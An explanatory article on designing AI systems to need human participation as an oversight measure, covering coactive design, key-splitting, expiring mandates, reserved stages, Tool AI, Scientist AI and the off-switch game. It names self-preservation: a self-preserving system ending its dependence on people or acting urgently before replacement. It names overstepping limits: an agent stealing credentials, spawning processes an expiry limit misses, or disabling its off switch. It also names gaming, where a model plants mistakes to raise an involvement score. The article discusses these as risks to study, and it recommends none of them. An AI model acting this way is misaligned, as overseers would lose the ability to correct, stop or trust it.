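# Designing AI systems to need people: deliberate human-machine interdependence as a safety measure

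## What it means to design a system that needs people

Deliberate interdependence means designing a system to need human participation even though the machine could do without it. Engineers usually automate a task to take people out of it, but some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers recommend keeping them necessary. They argue that human oversight keeps working when the system cannot run without it, and that people whom a system needs stay competent and keep some influence over what happens. Critics expect such arrangements to collapse under competition from systems that need nobody. Some also object that, even where such an arrangement lasts, it wastes resources and overrides people's choices for their own supposed good.

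The phrase "human in the loop" does not settle much in this dispute because it covers any arrangement in which a person takes part in a system's operation, whether or not the system needs that person. It applies both to someone who reads a machine's log once a month and to someone who must sign off before the system can act. Required participation is a narrower idea, meaning that the system stops or cannot complete the task without a human contribution. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing the two comes from research on teams of people and robots, which began as a critique of an older way of describing automation.

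### Levels of automation and their critics

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation while studying how people operate underwater robots remotely. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer proposes one action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the original table described "a single elemental decisive step", and that later designers applied it to whole missions. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he and Verplank expected.

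A loose group of researchers that included Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and Matthew Johnson thought the list led designers to ask the wrong question, which was how much the machine can do alone. They wanted designers to ask how the person and the machine affect each other while both are working. They called such work joint activity, meaning a sustained sequence of actions in which what one party does depends on what the other does. They took the idea from the linguistic work of Herbert Clark, who had compared playing a piece of music as a solo with playing it as a duet, where the notes may be the same but the process is quite different. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, held that joint activity depends on each party being able to predict the others' attitudes and actions. Christoffersen and Woods (2002),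 in *How to make automated systems team players*, held that people must be able to see what a machine partner is doing and will do next, and must be able to redirect it. Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, expanded such requirements into a research agenda.

One objection in the 2011 article is that the levels have no clear order. A machine that filters the options it fetches may leave the person very little to choose if the person has no other way to learn what the options are, even though fetching seems a lesser job than choosing. Johnson and colleagues also considered what happens when a designer removes the step in which the person asks the computer to select an action. The computer no longer depends on the person to begin the selection, so the person loses a way of directing it, and also stops seeing the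 options. The dependency in this example is already a safeguard, although Johnson and colleagues count its loss as a loss of effectiveness.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is what a machine can do without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. Because a mistake on Mars is so serious, their operators let them do less than they could do by themselves, and a sizeable team of engineers directed them in detail. The paper also cites a US Defense Science Board task force, which in 2012 advised the Department of Defense to stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy.

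### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) put the critique in precise terms. In the method they call coactive design, the designer first works out who will depend on whom, and for what, and then designs the machine's abilities to fit those dependencies.

The definitions start from capacity, the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do an activity competently on its own. A robot that knows how to fetch a can of soda still lacks the capacity if its battery will not last the trip. A party is dependent when it lacks a required capacity in a given context, and independent when it has it. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage required (hard) or opportunistic (soft) dependencies in joint activity, so it involves more than each party depending on the other.

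A cargo car in a train has a hard dependency on the engine because it cannot move without one. The engine, in turn, needs the car to hold the cargo. Work has a soft dependency on a colleague's message that says "I'm running late", because it could go on without the message but goes better with it.

In Johnson and colleagues' account, a relationship between parties needs a reason, which can be a missing capacity or what they call a regulatory relationship, such as an authority structure that permits some actions and forbids others. They add that the remedy for one dependency often creates another. For example, a blind person takes on a guide dog because they cannot see, but then has to control where the dog leads. That second dependency did not exist before the pairing and would end with it. Designers of human-machine systems therefore create dependencies all the time, mostly as by-products,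 whereas deliberate interdependence means creating one on purpose.

### The Blocks World for Teams experiment

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested their case in a simple simulation, described in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*. They paired each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology with a software agent, a program that acts on its own within limits. The student and the agent each moved a figure through nine rooms, picked up coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room.

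Every participant played once at each of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the person directed the agent step by step, telling it to go to a room, enter it and pick up a particular block. The next level combined some of these steps into larger commands. At the third, the person could tell the agent to find or deliver a block of a given colour, and the agent worked out where to search. At the highest, the agent could finish the entire task after a single command. The researchers programmed the agent never to make a mistake, so that misplaced trust in a faulty machine could not explain the results. They also deliberately left out nearly all support for coordination. The agent reported that it had completed a command and nothing else.

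As the agent's autonomy rose, participants ranked it as less of a burden to manage and issued fewer commands. They also ranked it as more opaque, meaning they had a weaker sense of what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends in the rankings were statistically significant (test statistics of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, against a threshold of 7.8).

Completion time is the weaker part of the evidence. On average, teams got faster up to the third level and slower at the fourth, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20, so differences at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if autonomy had no effect). Times varied by roughly 160 seconds from run to run, while a coordination mistake might add 30. Johnson and colleagues also report that 83% of participants did not get their fastest time at the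 highest level. This is weak evidence, because with four levels and no real difference between them, chance alone would produce the same result for about 75% of participants, or 18 people, compared with the 20 observed.

The error counts are better evidence. The person and the agent wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour almost only at the highest level, and the agent blocked the person's way into a room far more often at that level than at any other. Players lost ten boxes in the whole experiment, five of them at that level. When the researchers asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants named the third level and 17% the fourth.

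So a flawless machine that works beside a person and shares almost no information causes collisions and duplicated effort. The experiment does not separate the effects of autonomy from those of silence, though, because nobody played with a highly autonomous agent that also reported what it was doing. It is also weak evidence about a machine that needs no partner. At the highest level the agent could do the whole job, but a human player was still in the corridors, and the collisions and duplicated carrying required two players. The researchers never ran the agent by itself. It might have been slower alone, since two players can carry more than one, and a pair of agents with a shared memory might have beaten every mixed team.

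### When the machine can do the whole job

The original argument for interdependence was therefore about performance, and it assumed that machines would always be flawed. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in an earlier paper also titled *Coactive Design*, wrote that robots, "like their creators, will always be imperfect", and inferred that people must stay involved at some level. Bradshaw and colleagues judged full autonomy, in the simple sense people usually intend, "barely possible". This was a fair description of robots on Mars or in disaster zones around 2010. It is a much less safe assumption about office and software work today, and the argument for deliberate interdependence has to hold up where that assumption is false.

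If a machine has the full capacity for a task, then by the 2014 definitions it no longer depends on people through incapacity. Soft dependencies remain, since a person may still contribute something useful, but by definition the work can go on without them. A person's contribution stays necessary only if someone makes it so, either by using authority to forbid the machine to act alone or by designing the system to withhold something the machine needs.

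This reverses a judgment in the earlier literature. Bradshaw and colleagues used the term "under-reliance" for cases where operators hold a machine below its ability, as with the Mars rovers, and they treated it as an error that designers should avoid. Advocates of deliberate interdependence recommend holding machines back in this way, so they need a reason other than the speed or quality of the work. Johnson and colleagues offer the start of one near the end of the earlier *Coactive Design* paper, where they suggest that people will want to be involved in what machines do for them even when the work doesn't require their skill.

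*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why people might continue to take part once AI systems are highly capable.

An AI system needs people on technical or complementarity grounds when it lacks some ability, or when it differs from people in a way that makes the two work better together. In developing a new food, for example, the system can propose recipes and people can taste them. Fourati and colleagues do not count on this need to last, because a later system may acquire the missing ability or get the same result another way.

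The normative or developmental ground for needing people applies where taking part has value of its own. A physician who is accountable for a treatment needs to review and authorise it, no matter how good the AI's recommendation is. A student works through a proof to learn to do it themselves. This ground holds however much AI improves, as long as people still value participation.

The emergence ground, the paper's main concern, covers tasks whose target is not fixed at the start. Someone asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop, looks at several attempts, and realises they want a warm neighbourhood café. In the paper's notation, the next round's target is G(t+1) = Φ(H(t)), where H(t) is the whole history of the interaction so far and Φ is the process that updates the target. For some tasks, nobody can recover the final target from the opening request alone.

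An obvious objection is that a capable enough system would predict the café and produce it at once. Fourati and colleagues answer that the person might well turn it down, because the comparisons that would have made it attractive never took place. If the system supplies a convincing explanation along with the picture, they say, that explanation has helped to form the target, and the joint process has only been "compressed into a single persuasive exchange". This answer preserves the theory, but it lets human participation shrink to reading one well-made message, which is not much of a check on the machine that wrote it. Fourati and colleagues also concede that people can more or less entirely hand over tasks with settled targets, such as sorting records or converting units.

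The safety argument draws on both the technical and the normative grounds. Fourati and colleagues put oversight and correction under the technical ground, and inspecting, contesting and authorising under the normative one. If people are there to catch the machine's mistakes, the case for needing them weakens as mistakes become rarer, and it fails once human checks introduce more errors than they remove. A low error rate does not settle the matter, however, if people are there because someone must be able to refuse. Another version of the argument, which fits neither ground neatly, is that a machine can be excellent at a task and still pursue something its owners never intended, in which case greater ability makes an outside check more valuable.

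The other claimed benefits are somewhat easier to classify. Keeping people competent is a developmental reason. Keeping them influential has a normative aim, but it works by preserving their bargaining power, which is different from the value of taking part. It responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over economies, states and culture as these stop needing human labour and thought. The emergence reason adds little to the safety argument in routine work, where the goal is usually clear.

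### Two questions to ask of any design

Many arrangements can pass for "needing" a person, so it helps to ask of each one what stops if the person does nothing and what it would take to remove the need.

The first question is related to a robotics measure called neglect tolerance, proposed by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it becomes unproductive. Johnson and colleagues used it to rank their four levels of autonomy, and at the highest level it was infinite. Asking the question also helps identify designs that look more collaborative than they are. In a system of Fong's from 2001, which Johnson and colleagues admired and built on, a robot asked its operator questions such as "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, the robot used its own judgment, so the operator's help was useful but not required.

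The second question is how hard it would be for the system's owner, or the system itself, to remove the need for the person. The owner might have to spend money or engineering time, or take on legal risk. The system might have to obtain a password or forge an input. If one administrator can switch off the requirement in a settings menu, it will be switched off once somebody finds it inconvenient.

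A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. A company has an AI agent that pays supplier invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, works out what the company owes, and is nearly always right. The company could build it in three ways.

| Version (illustrative) | If the person does nothing | Cost of removing the need |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays and logs the payment | All payments go out, correct or not | None, because there is no need to remove |
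| The agent asks for a click before it pays | Payments wait | Low: one changed setting, or a short script that clicks |
| The agent cannot release money until a person supplies an independently derived amount and a key | Payments wait | Higher: the owner must hand over the key and rebuild the payment check; the agent would have to obtain the key and supply the second amount itself |

The person who reads the log in the first version is in the loop and can complain afterwards, perhaps in time to get the money back. The click in the second version answers an approval prompt, a request to accept or reject an action the machine has already chosen. This version passes the first question, since no money moves without the click. But the click may not add any information the agent lacked. Suppose the agent misreads a delivery worth 1,480 euros as 4,180, and the screen shows 4,180 and a button. A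 clerk who presses the button without looking anything up sends the wrong sum, and the company's records now show that a human approved it.

In the third version, the clerk never sees the agent's figure. The clerk calculates 1,480 from the contract and the delivery note and enters it. A payment service that the agent does not control compares the two amounts and releases the money only if they match and the clerk's key is present. In this case the amounts differ, so the service holds the payment.

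Sheridan and Verplank's list would put both the click and the independent amount at about level 5, because in both cases the computer acts if a person consents. Adding a timer to the click version is a much smaller change, but it would move the design to level 6. The agent would then pay after an hour unless someone objected, so a person who did nothing would no longer stop the payment.

The 2014 definitions don't quite fit the third version. The agent has all the knowledge and skill the job requires but lacks one resource, the key. Strictly, that is a missing capacity, but the key is missing only because somebody decided to withhold it, and the agent would no longer lack it once the owner reversed that decision. The first question is therefore not enough on its own, and we also have to consider how hard the dependence would be to remove.

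The third version is not necessarily the best choice. The clerk repeats work the agent has already done, usually correctly, and suppliers with valid invoices wait for payment when the clerk is ill. The two questions also cover only the design, so evidence is needed to establish how carefully people read approval prompts in practice. Even the stronger design can weaken without any change to the software. If the clerk gets into the habit of copying the figure from the agent's log into the box, the amount is no longer independent, and the step becomes a slower approval click that also requires a key.

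## Ways to build the need for a person into a system

The invoice system combines two designs that can also be used separately. The clerk supplies a key, which divides authority over the payment between the clerk and the agent, and an amount worked out independently, which reserves part of the work for the clerk. Designers can also give a machine a task that lapses unless somebody renews it, build a machine that answers questions but takes no action, or train a machine whose own calculations favour consulting people.

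### Divided authority

Two-person rules are much older than AI. A bank may split a vault's combination between two employees, and armed forces require two people to act together to launch certain nuclear weapons. Divided authority applies the same rule to a person and a machine. The machine prepares an action, and the person uses a credential to permit it. If the person is absent or unwilling, the action waits.

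The strength of the arrangement depends on what checks the credential. If the check is a line in the machine's own software, anybody who can edit the software can delete it, and that may include the machine. A separate payment service is harder to bypass, and a signing key that exists only in pieces is harder still. Cryptographers call this technique secret sharing. As a toy example, suppose the secret is the digit 7. The designer draws a random digit, say 9, and gives it to the person. The machine gets 8, because 9 + 8 = 17, which ends in 7. The 8 reveals nothing by itself, since the secret could be any digit, depending on which one the person holds. Real keys are far too long to guess, and some schemes let the two holders produce a signature together without assembling the key in one place.

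Divided authority guarantees a person the means to intervene, which is one of four conditions for an effective overseer that Sterz and colleagues set and Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The person also needs enough knowledge to recognise a problem, command of their own faculties, and the motivation to do the job properly, and divided authority does not provide these.

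The owner can remove the need for a person by giving the machine that person's share. For example, someone might save the clerk's password in a script so that payments can go out at weekends. This is very easy if one company controls both shares, and much harder if a bank or another outside body holds one.

To get past a lock that requires a person's credential, the machine would have to steal the credential, forge it, or talk the holder into using it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent with access to the same interfaces as a human user can impersonate people or spend from a stored credit card without setting off any warning. A credential stored in a browser's password manager therefore offers poor protection, and a physical token in the holder's pocket is better. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*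 (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system with a strong goal of preserving itself would have reason to end its dependence on people, because the people it needs can also switch it off. If that is right, the lock gives such a system a motive to break it, even though these are the systems that most need one.

Owners also weaken the design when they try to make it convenient. Suppose a fraudulent request has a 2% chance of fooling any one key holder, and the company appoints five so that somebody is always available. If any one of them can approve, a fraudulent request sent to all five gets through about 10% of the time. If two must approve, the figure falls to about 0.4%. Both figures assume the five make mistakes independently, which might not be true if they all receive the same persuasive message.

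### Expiring mandates

An expiring mandate requires less attention than a key, which a person has to use every time. The machine may do anything within its task until a set time, then stops unless a person renews the mandate. The main attraction of this design is that the system halts without anyone having to notice a fault. Trains have long had a similar device, a handle or pedal that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Computer administrators similarly issue credentials that last a few hours.

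Shorter mandates limit how much an agent can do after its supervisor disappears, but they take more of the supervisor's time. In an illustrative case, an agent makes 30 payments an hour around the clock, and its supervisor needs ten minutes to review its work before each renewal. With eight-hour mandates, the reviews take half an hour a day. If the supervisor disappears at a random moment, the agent makes an average of 120 more payments before it stops, and at most 240. With one-hour mandates, the average falls to 15, but the reviews take four hours a day.

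Thomas Herrmann, who studies how people work with information technology, has developed a related idea with the opposite default. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) builds on his earlier work with Schmidt, which defines an intervention as something a user does to change an automated process temporarily. A system is intervenable if its interface shows people the relevant parts of the process, suggests steps they could take, and lets them easily start, revise and end an intervention.

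His main example is a car that parks itself. If the driver sees small children approaching, she can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree, she can take the wheel or tell the car to turn earlier this time. His taxonomy extends the idea to decisions about single cases. When an AI system warns that a factory pump is about to fail, the plant operator can reject the warning or raise the pressure threshold for this one case. She can also keep a spare pump ready and let the old one run to learn whether the warning was right.

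In all these cases, the intervention ends after a certain time or event and the automation resumes. Herrmann considers this an advantage because users cannot forget to switch the system back. But it also means that an intervenable system carries on if the person does nothing, so it does not need a person even though people can change what it does.

Herrmann has a good reason for that default. He expects people to live and work among many automated processes at once, as in a smart home, and thinks they will lack the time and capacity to supervise each one. If a system needs routine correction, he would rather replace or reconfigure it. The same reasoning is a serious objection to expiring mandates. A person responsible for 40 agents on one-hour mandates would get a renewal request every 90 seconds on average, and would presumably stop reading them.

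An owner can easily remove the need for a person by lengthening the term or scheduling a script to renew it. An agent that can reach the renewal credential could do the same. It could also start another process that has no expiry date, so the limit has to cover everything the agent starts. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a self-preserving system may have reason to act urgently if it knows a new version will replace it, even without confidence that its plan will work. Knowing an expiry date in advance might have a similar effect on future systems, though this is conjecture.

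Stopping can itself be dangerous. A car whose mandate lapses on a motorway cannot safely cut its engine, and an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more damage by halting than by finishing. The designer has to provide a safe way to stop, such as pulling over or restoring the old records. The machine has to carry out that last step without the person, so the need for a mandate cannot be absolute.

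### Reserved stages

A reserved stage requires a person to do part of the work, whereas permission and renewal can both be reduced to a click. People might set the goal, choose between plans, or record a judgement before they see the machine's. Without them, the machine would lack a goal, a chosen plan, or a second opinion to compare with its own.

These stages do not give people equal control. Suppose a transport authority asks a machine for three new bus networks and its board picks one. The board can choose only among the networks the machine produced, which might not include the one it would have liked best. Johnson and colleagues made a similar point about software that filters the options it fetches. Setting the goal gives people more say at the start but less later, because a broad goal leaves many decisions to whoever carries it out. Judging first protects a person's view from the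 machine's influence, and researchers have run experiments to test whether it also improves decisions.

Faas and colleagues studied which parts of a job people want to keep. They ran four workshops, each with three psychologists or computer scientists, in which participants checked the grades an AI system had given to students' answers. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points the system had awarded wrongly, making sure it treated borderline cases fairly, or concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. They said they needed, among other things, to contribute meaningfully to the process.

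The workshops support leaving borderline cases to people, since human judgement plausibly adds something there. They also show why designers shouldn't simply ask overseers what they would like to do, since the answers people enjoy grading may not be the ones the machine got wrong. The evidence is thin, because the groups were small, the researchers set the time limit, and they collected only opinions and paper prototypes, which can't show how many errors each approach would catch.

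A stage reserved for a person is easy to fill with something else. The system needs a goal, a choice or a number, which another AI model can supply. The owner may not even need another model, because a standing instruction such as "keep increasing sales" provides a goal indefinitely. The designer can require proof that a particular person made the entry, which combines the reserved stage with divided authority, but the proof can't show whether that person did the thinking. A reserved stage therefore depends more than a key does on people continuing to take the work seriously. Some organisations also reserve whole tasks for people, scheduling manual work to keep them in practice.

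### Withheld autonomy

The broadest design lets only people act. The system may contain more knowledge than any of its users have, but it only answers questions, and a person has to decide what to do with the answers. If that person withdraws, the system may keep producing answers, but no action follows.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre defends a version of this idea in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, substantially revised in March 2025). He argues that developers should build what he calls Tool AI instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is very capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but weak. He thinks systems with two of the three properties need careful management,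 and that nobody should build one with high levels of all three until its makers can guarantee its safety. The essay's website lists measures to enforce this limit, including caps on computing power and strict liability for developers.

In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre explains that to control such tools, people must be centrally involved in what the system does and must not delegate the key decisions to it. Where the system does act by itself, it needs a guarantee that limits what it can do, by which he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that programmers will eventually prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a person can shut it down. They can currently do this only for short programs and simple properties, so the guarantee he wants for powerful AI remains a research goal.

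Aguirre admits that his plan would delay medical advances, and he considers this a real drawback. But he argues that AGI could still be built later if someone finds a safe way to do it, whereas a disaster might be permanent. His plan also allows a fair amount of autonomy in systems that are narrow or not very capable. Some of these could run without anyone present, so the plan more reliably keeps people making the decisions at the top of a process than it keeps them involved throughout.

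Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, draw their line in a different place. They describe five levels of AI agent according to how much of a program's course the model controls:

- At the lowest level the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next.
- A router chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
- A tool-calling system also chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
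- A multi-step agent decides whether to continue and what to do next, using functions that people have provided.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and executes it.

They oppose only the last of these. They examined how handing over control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grew with autonomy, particularly assistance and efficiency, but so did risks to privacy, safety and security. They found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by cross-checking different warning systems.

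Mitchell and colleagues base their case on a review of research and product marketing, with no measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. The missile story is good evidence for consulting people who have separate sources of information, but weaker evidence for keeping people in systems where they see only what the machine shows them. Defenders of full autonomy say it could compensate for human error and help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply briefly that people should keep some control even over an AGI.

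The boundary is also hard to apply. In their text, a fully autonomous agent writes and executes code "beyond predefined constraints", but in their table of levels it only has to create and execute new code. A coding agent that works inside a sealed test environment would be fully autonomous by the table but perhaps not by the text. A ban on the top level would also do little to keep people necessary, because a multi-step agent can run all night using functions that somebody approved months earlier.

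### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, led by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most technically developed attempt to build a capable system that does not act. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It proposes limiting the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

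*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a component called the Predictor, which is made and used in three stages. First, software labels the training material to distinguish claims people made from facts about the world. For example, a web page asserting that the Earth is flat is labelled as evidence that someone asserted it. Training then moves the Predictor's estimates towards the probability that a rational observer would assign to any statement, given all that evidence. It never rewards a prediction for what happens after people hear it, so it gives the system no direct incentive to steer events. In the last stage, ordinary code sends questions to the Predictor and releases or withholds the answers.

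That code includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer or permitting an action, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system goes ahead and if it abstains. It then compares the log-odds of the two probabilities, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). As an illustration, if the harm has a 1% chance when the system abstains and a 2% chance when it answers, the log-odds are about −4.6 and −3.9, so answering raises them by 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold the answer.

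Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards this pattern. The proof covers only harm that can be foreseen from the evidence. It also relies on labelling software for which the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm, so no one has yet built the full system.

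Whether Scientist AI needs people depends on how they use it. When a biologist asks which of two hypotheses is more likely and then runs the experiment herself, the work stops without her. But the same Predictor can supervise an AI agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The deployment software compares the Predictor's forecasts with preset safety thresholds and then permits or blocks the patch. People chose the thresholds, but the agent would continue to install patches without them. The guardrail may make the agent much safer, but a second machine does the checking that a person might have done.

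An owner can also turn the Predictor into an agent with a program that lists possible actions and asks the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal. The program takes the most promising action, reports the result to the Predictor and repeats. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe essentially this conversion as something bad actors might do, and call for technical, security and legal measures against it. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the next step in his research is an agentic Scientist AI built from the same kind of questions. He argues that it would keep the safety guarantees, partly because the Predictor would also estimate how far to trust its own answers and could reject questions it cannot answer reliably.

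Scientist AI is therefore better protected against the machine removing the need for a person than against its owners doing so. An owner with full access to the Predictor could easily remove the need, perhaps with a short program and a connection to some tools. The Predictor, if training works as its designers intend, has no goals and so no reason to remove it. Publishing the model would weaken the protection further because, as Aguirre notes of AI models generally, users can strip most safeguards from a model once they can download and modify it.

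### Learned deference and the off-switch game

The remaining design gives the machine a reason to consult a person before acting, instead of trying to stop it from acting alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a reason exists.

The game has one robot, one person and one possible action, whose value to the person is u. The person can judge whether u is positive, while the robot has only a probability distribution over u. The robot's designers built it to maximise value for the person. It can act immediately, which yields u, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

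If the robot decides alone, it compares the average value of acting with zero and takes the better option, which is worth max(E[u], 0). The symbol E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. If it waits for a person who judges perfectly, the action happens only when it is good, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[u] and 0, which gives

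E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

Waiting is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either way.

As an illustration, suppose the value of the robot's action, u, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person with perfect judgment would allow the action if it were good and block it if it were bad, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by 4, on average, if it leaves its off switch enabled and defers than if it acts immediately.

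Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, they approve a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2 only when e is below 0.4, so a person who is wrong more than 40% of the time makes the outcome worse than if the robot had simply acted.

The 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. If a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 10, and the action is good with probability p of at least one half, then acting is worth 20p − 10. Deferring to a person who is wrong with probability e is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p, so the person must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead.

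| Probability that the action is good (illustrative) | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

As the robot's uncertainty disappears, the incentive to consult anyone disappears with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same result for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

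Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(u) is the probability that the person lets the action proceed and π′(u) is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement increase the gain, and confident estimates that a person might wrongly overrule reduce it. Their example of a case where deference makes no sense is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and nobody should give the toddler a big red off switch.

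The possibility of rare but severe harm can preserve an agent's incentive to defer to a person. Suppose, for illustration, that an action has a 99% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 500 units of harm. Acting is still worth 4.9 on average, but deferring is better as long as the person errs less than about 34% of the time. When the possible good and harm were equal, that threshold was 1%. An agent that correctly weighs disasters would therefore keep asking about dangerous actions long after it had stopped asking about routine ones, which is roughly what most people would want.

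The agent compares these values using its own estimates, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, the action is good only 60% of the time. If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring is really worth 5 and acting 2. But if the agent wrongly puts the chance of a good outcome at 99%, it calculates 8.9 for deferring and 9.8 for acting, so it acts. It skips human correction because of the same mistake that makes correction valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

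Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and accomplish less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks the problem as a game where chance first sets the action's value, describes the same need for balance.

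Two simplifications in the original game also favour deferring to the person. First, the robot loses nothing by asking. If the delay from asking lowered the payoff by 0.2, the robot in the 0.99 row of the table would never ask, even with a perfect judge available. Second, the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

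Learned deference therefore gives an agent a reason to consult people, which is weaker than a need for them because nothing outside the agent stops it from acting alone. An owner can reduce the consultation by training the agent on more data about what people want, which most owners would like to do anyway. As the agent becomes more confident, it consults people less, without having to steal or forge anything.

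### Training for human involvement and agency

Recent proposals would make involving people a training objective in its own right. A developer could reward a model for bringing people into a task at the points where their contribution would matter most. A model helping someone write a history book, for example, might gather the facts and then ask which interpretation the author finds convincing and why. Open questions would work better than a short menu with a recommended answer, which people can accept without much thought. Some advocates also want to use interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, to help identify where human input would be useful and whether a model's questions affect its work. They would leave the machine routine jobs, such as translating a program from one language to another.

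It is hard to reward a model for involving people without also rewarding it for only appearing to. A model that earns credit for each question may ask questions and ignore the answers. If the score counts how often people contradict the model, the model can raise its score by planting mistakes for them to find. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

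Another approach is to try to measure human agency directly. Information theorists define empowerment as the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens afterwards. If someone's choices can reliably produce any of four outcomes, their empowerment is two bits, because two yes-or-no choices distinguish four possibilities. If an assistant brings about the same result whatever the person does, their empowerment is zero. A developer could train an assistant to keep this number high. However, the measure doesn't account for whether the person cares about the outcomes, so a choice among four button colours scores as highly as a choice among four medical treatments.

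A system can also greatly empower a person without needing them at all. For example, an assistant may offer many choices but proceed with a default when nobody answers. And if a model asks only because it was trained to, an owner who tires of the questions can retrain it or tell it to stop, without having to break a lock or persuade anyone to give up a key.

### The five designs compared

Combining these methods may cover weaknesses that each has alone. The comparison below assumes that one owner controls the whole system. The owner's costs go up if somebody else holds the key or the law requires a person's involvement.

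| Design | What stops without the person | Cost to the owner of removing the need | What the machine would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | Each action that requires the key | Low if the owner can hand over the key; higher if a separate service must change | Steal or forge the credential, or persuade its holder |
| Expiring mandates | All work under the mandate, once it runs out | Low: a longer term or a script that renews it | Obtain the renewal credential, or start a process the limit does not cover |
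| Reserved stages | Work that needs a human goal, choice or judgement | Low: a standing instruction, or another model's answer | Supply the missing input itself and pass it off as a person's |
| Withheld autonomy | Everything beyond producing answers | Low with full access to the model: a short program and some tools | Influence people through its answers, or gain access to tools |
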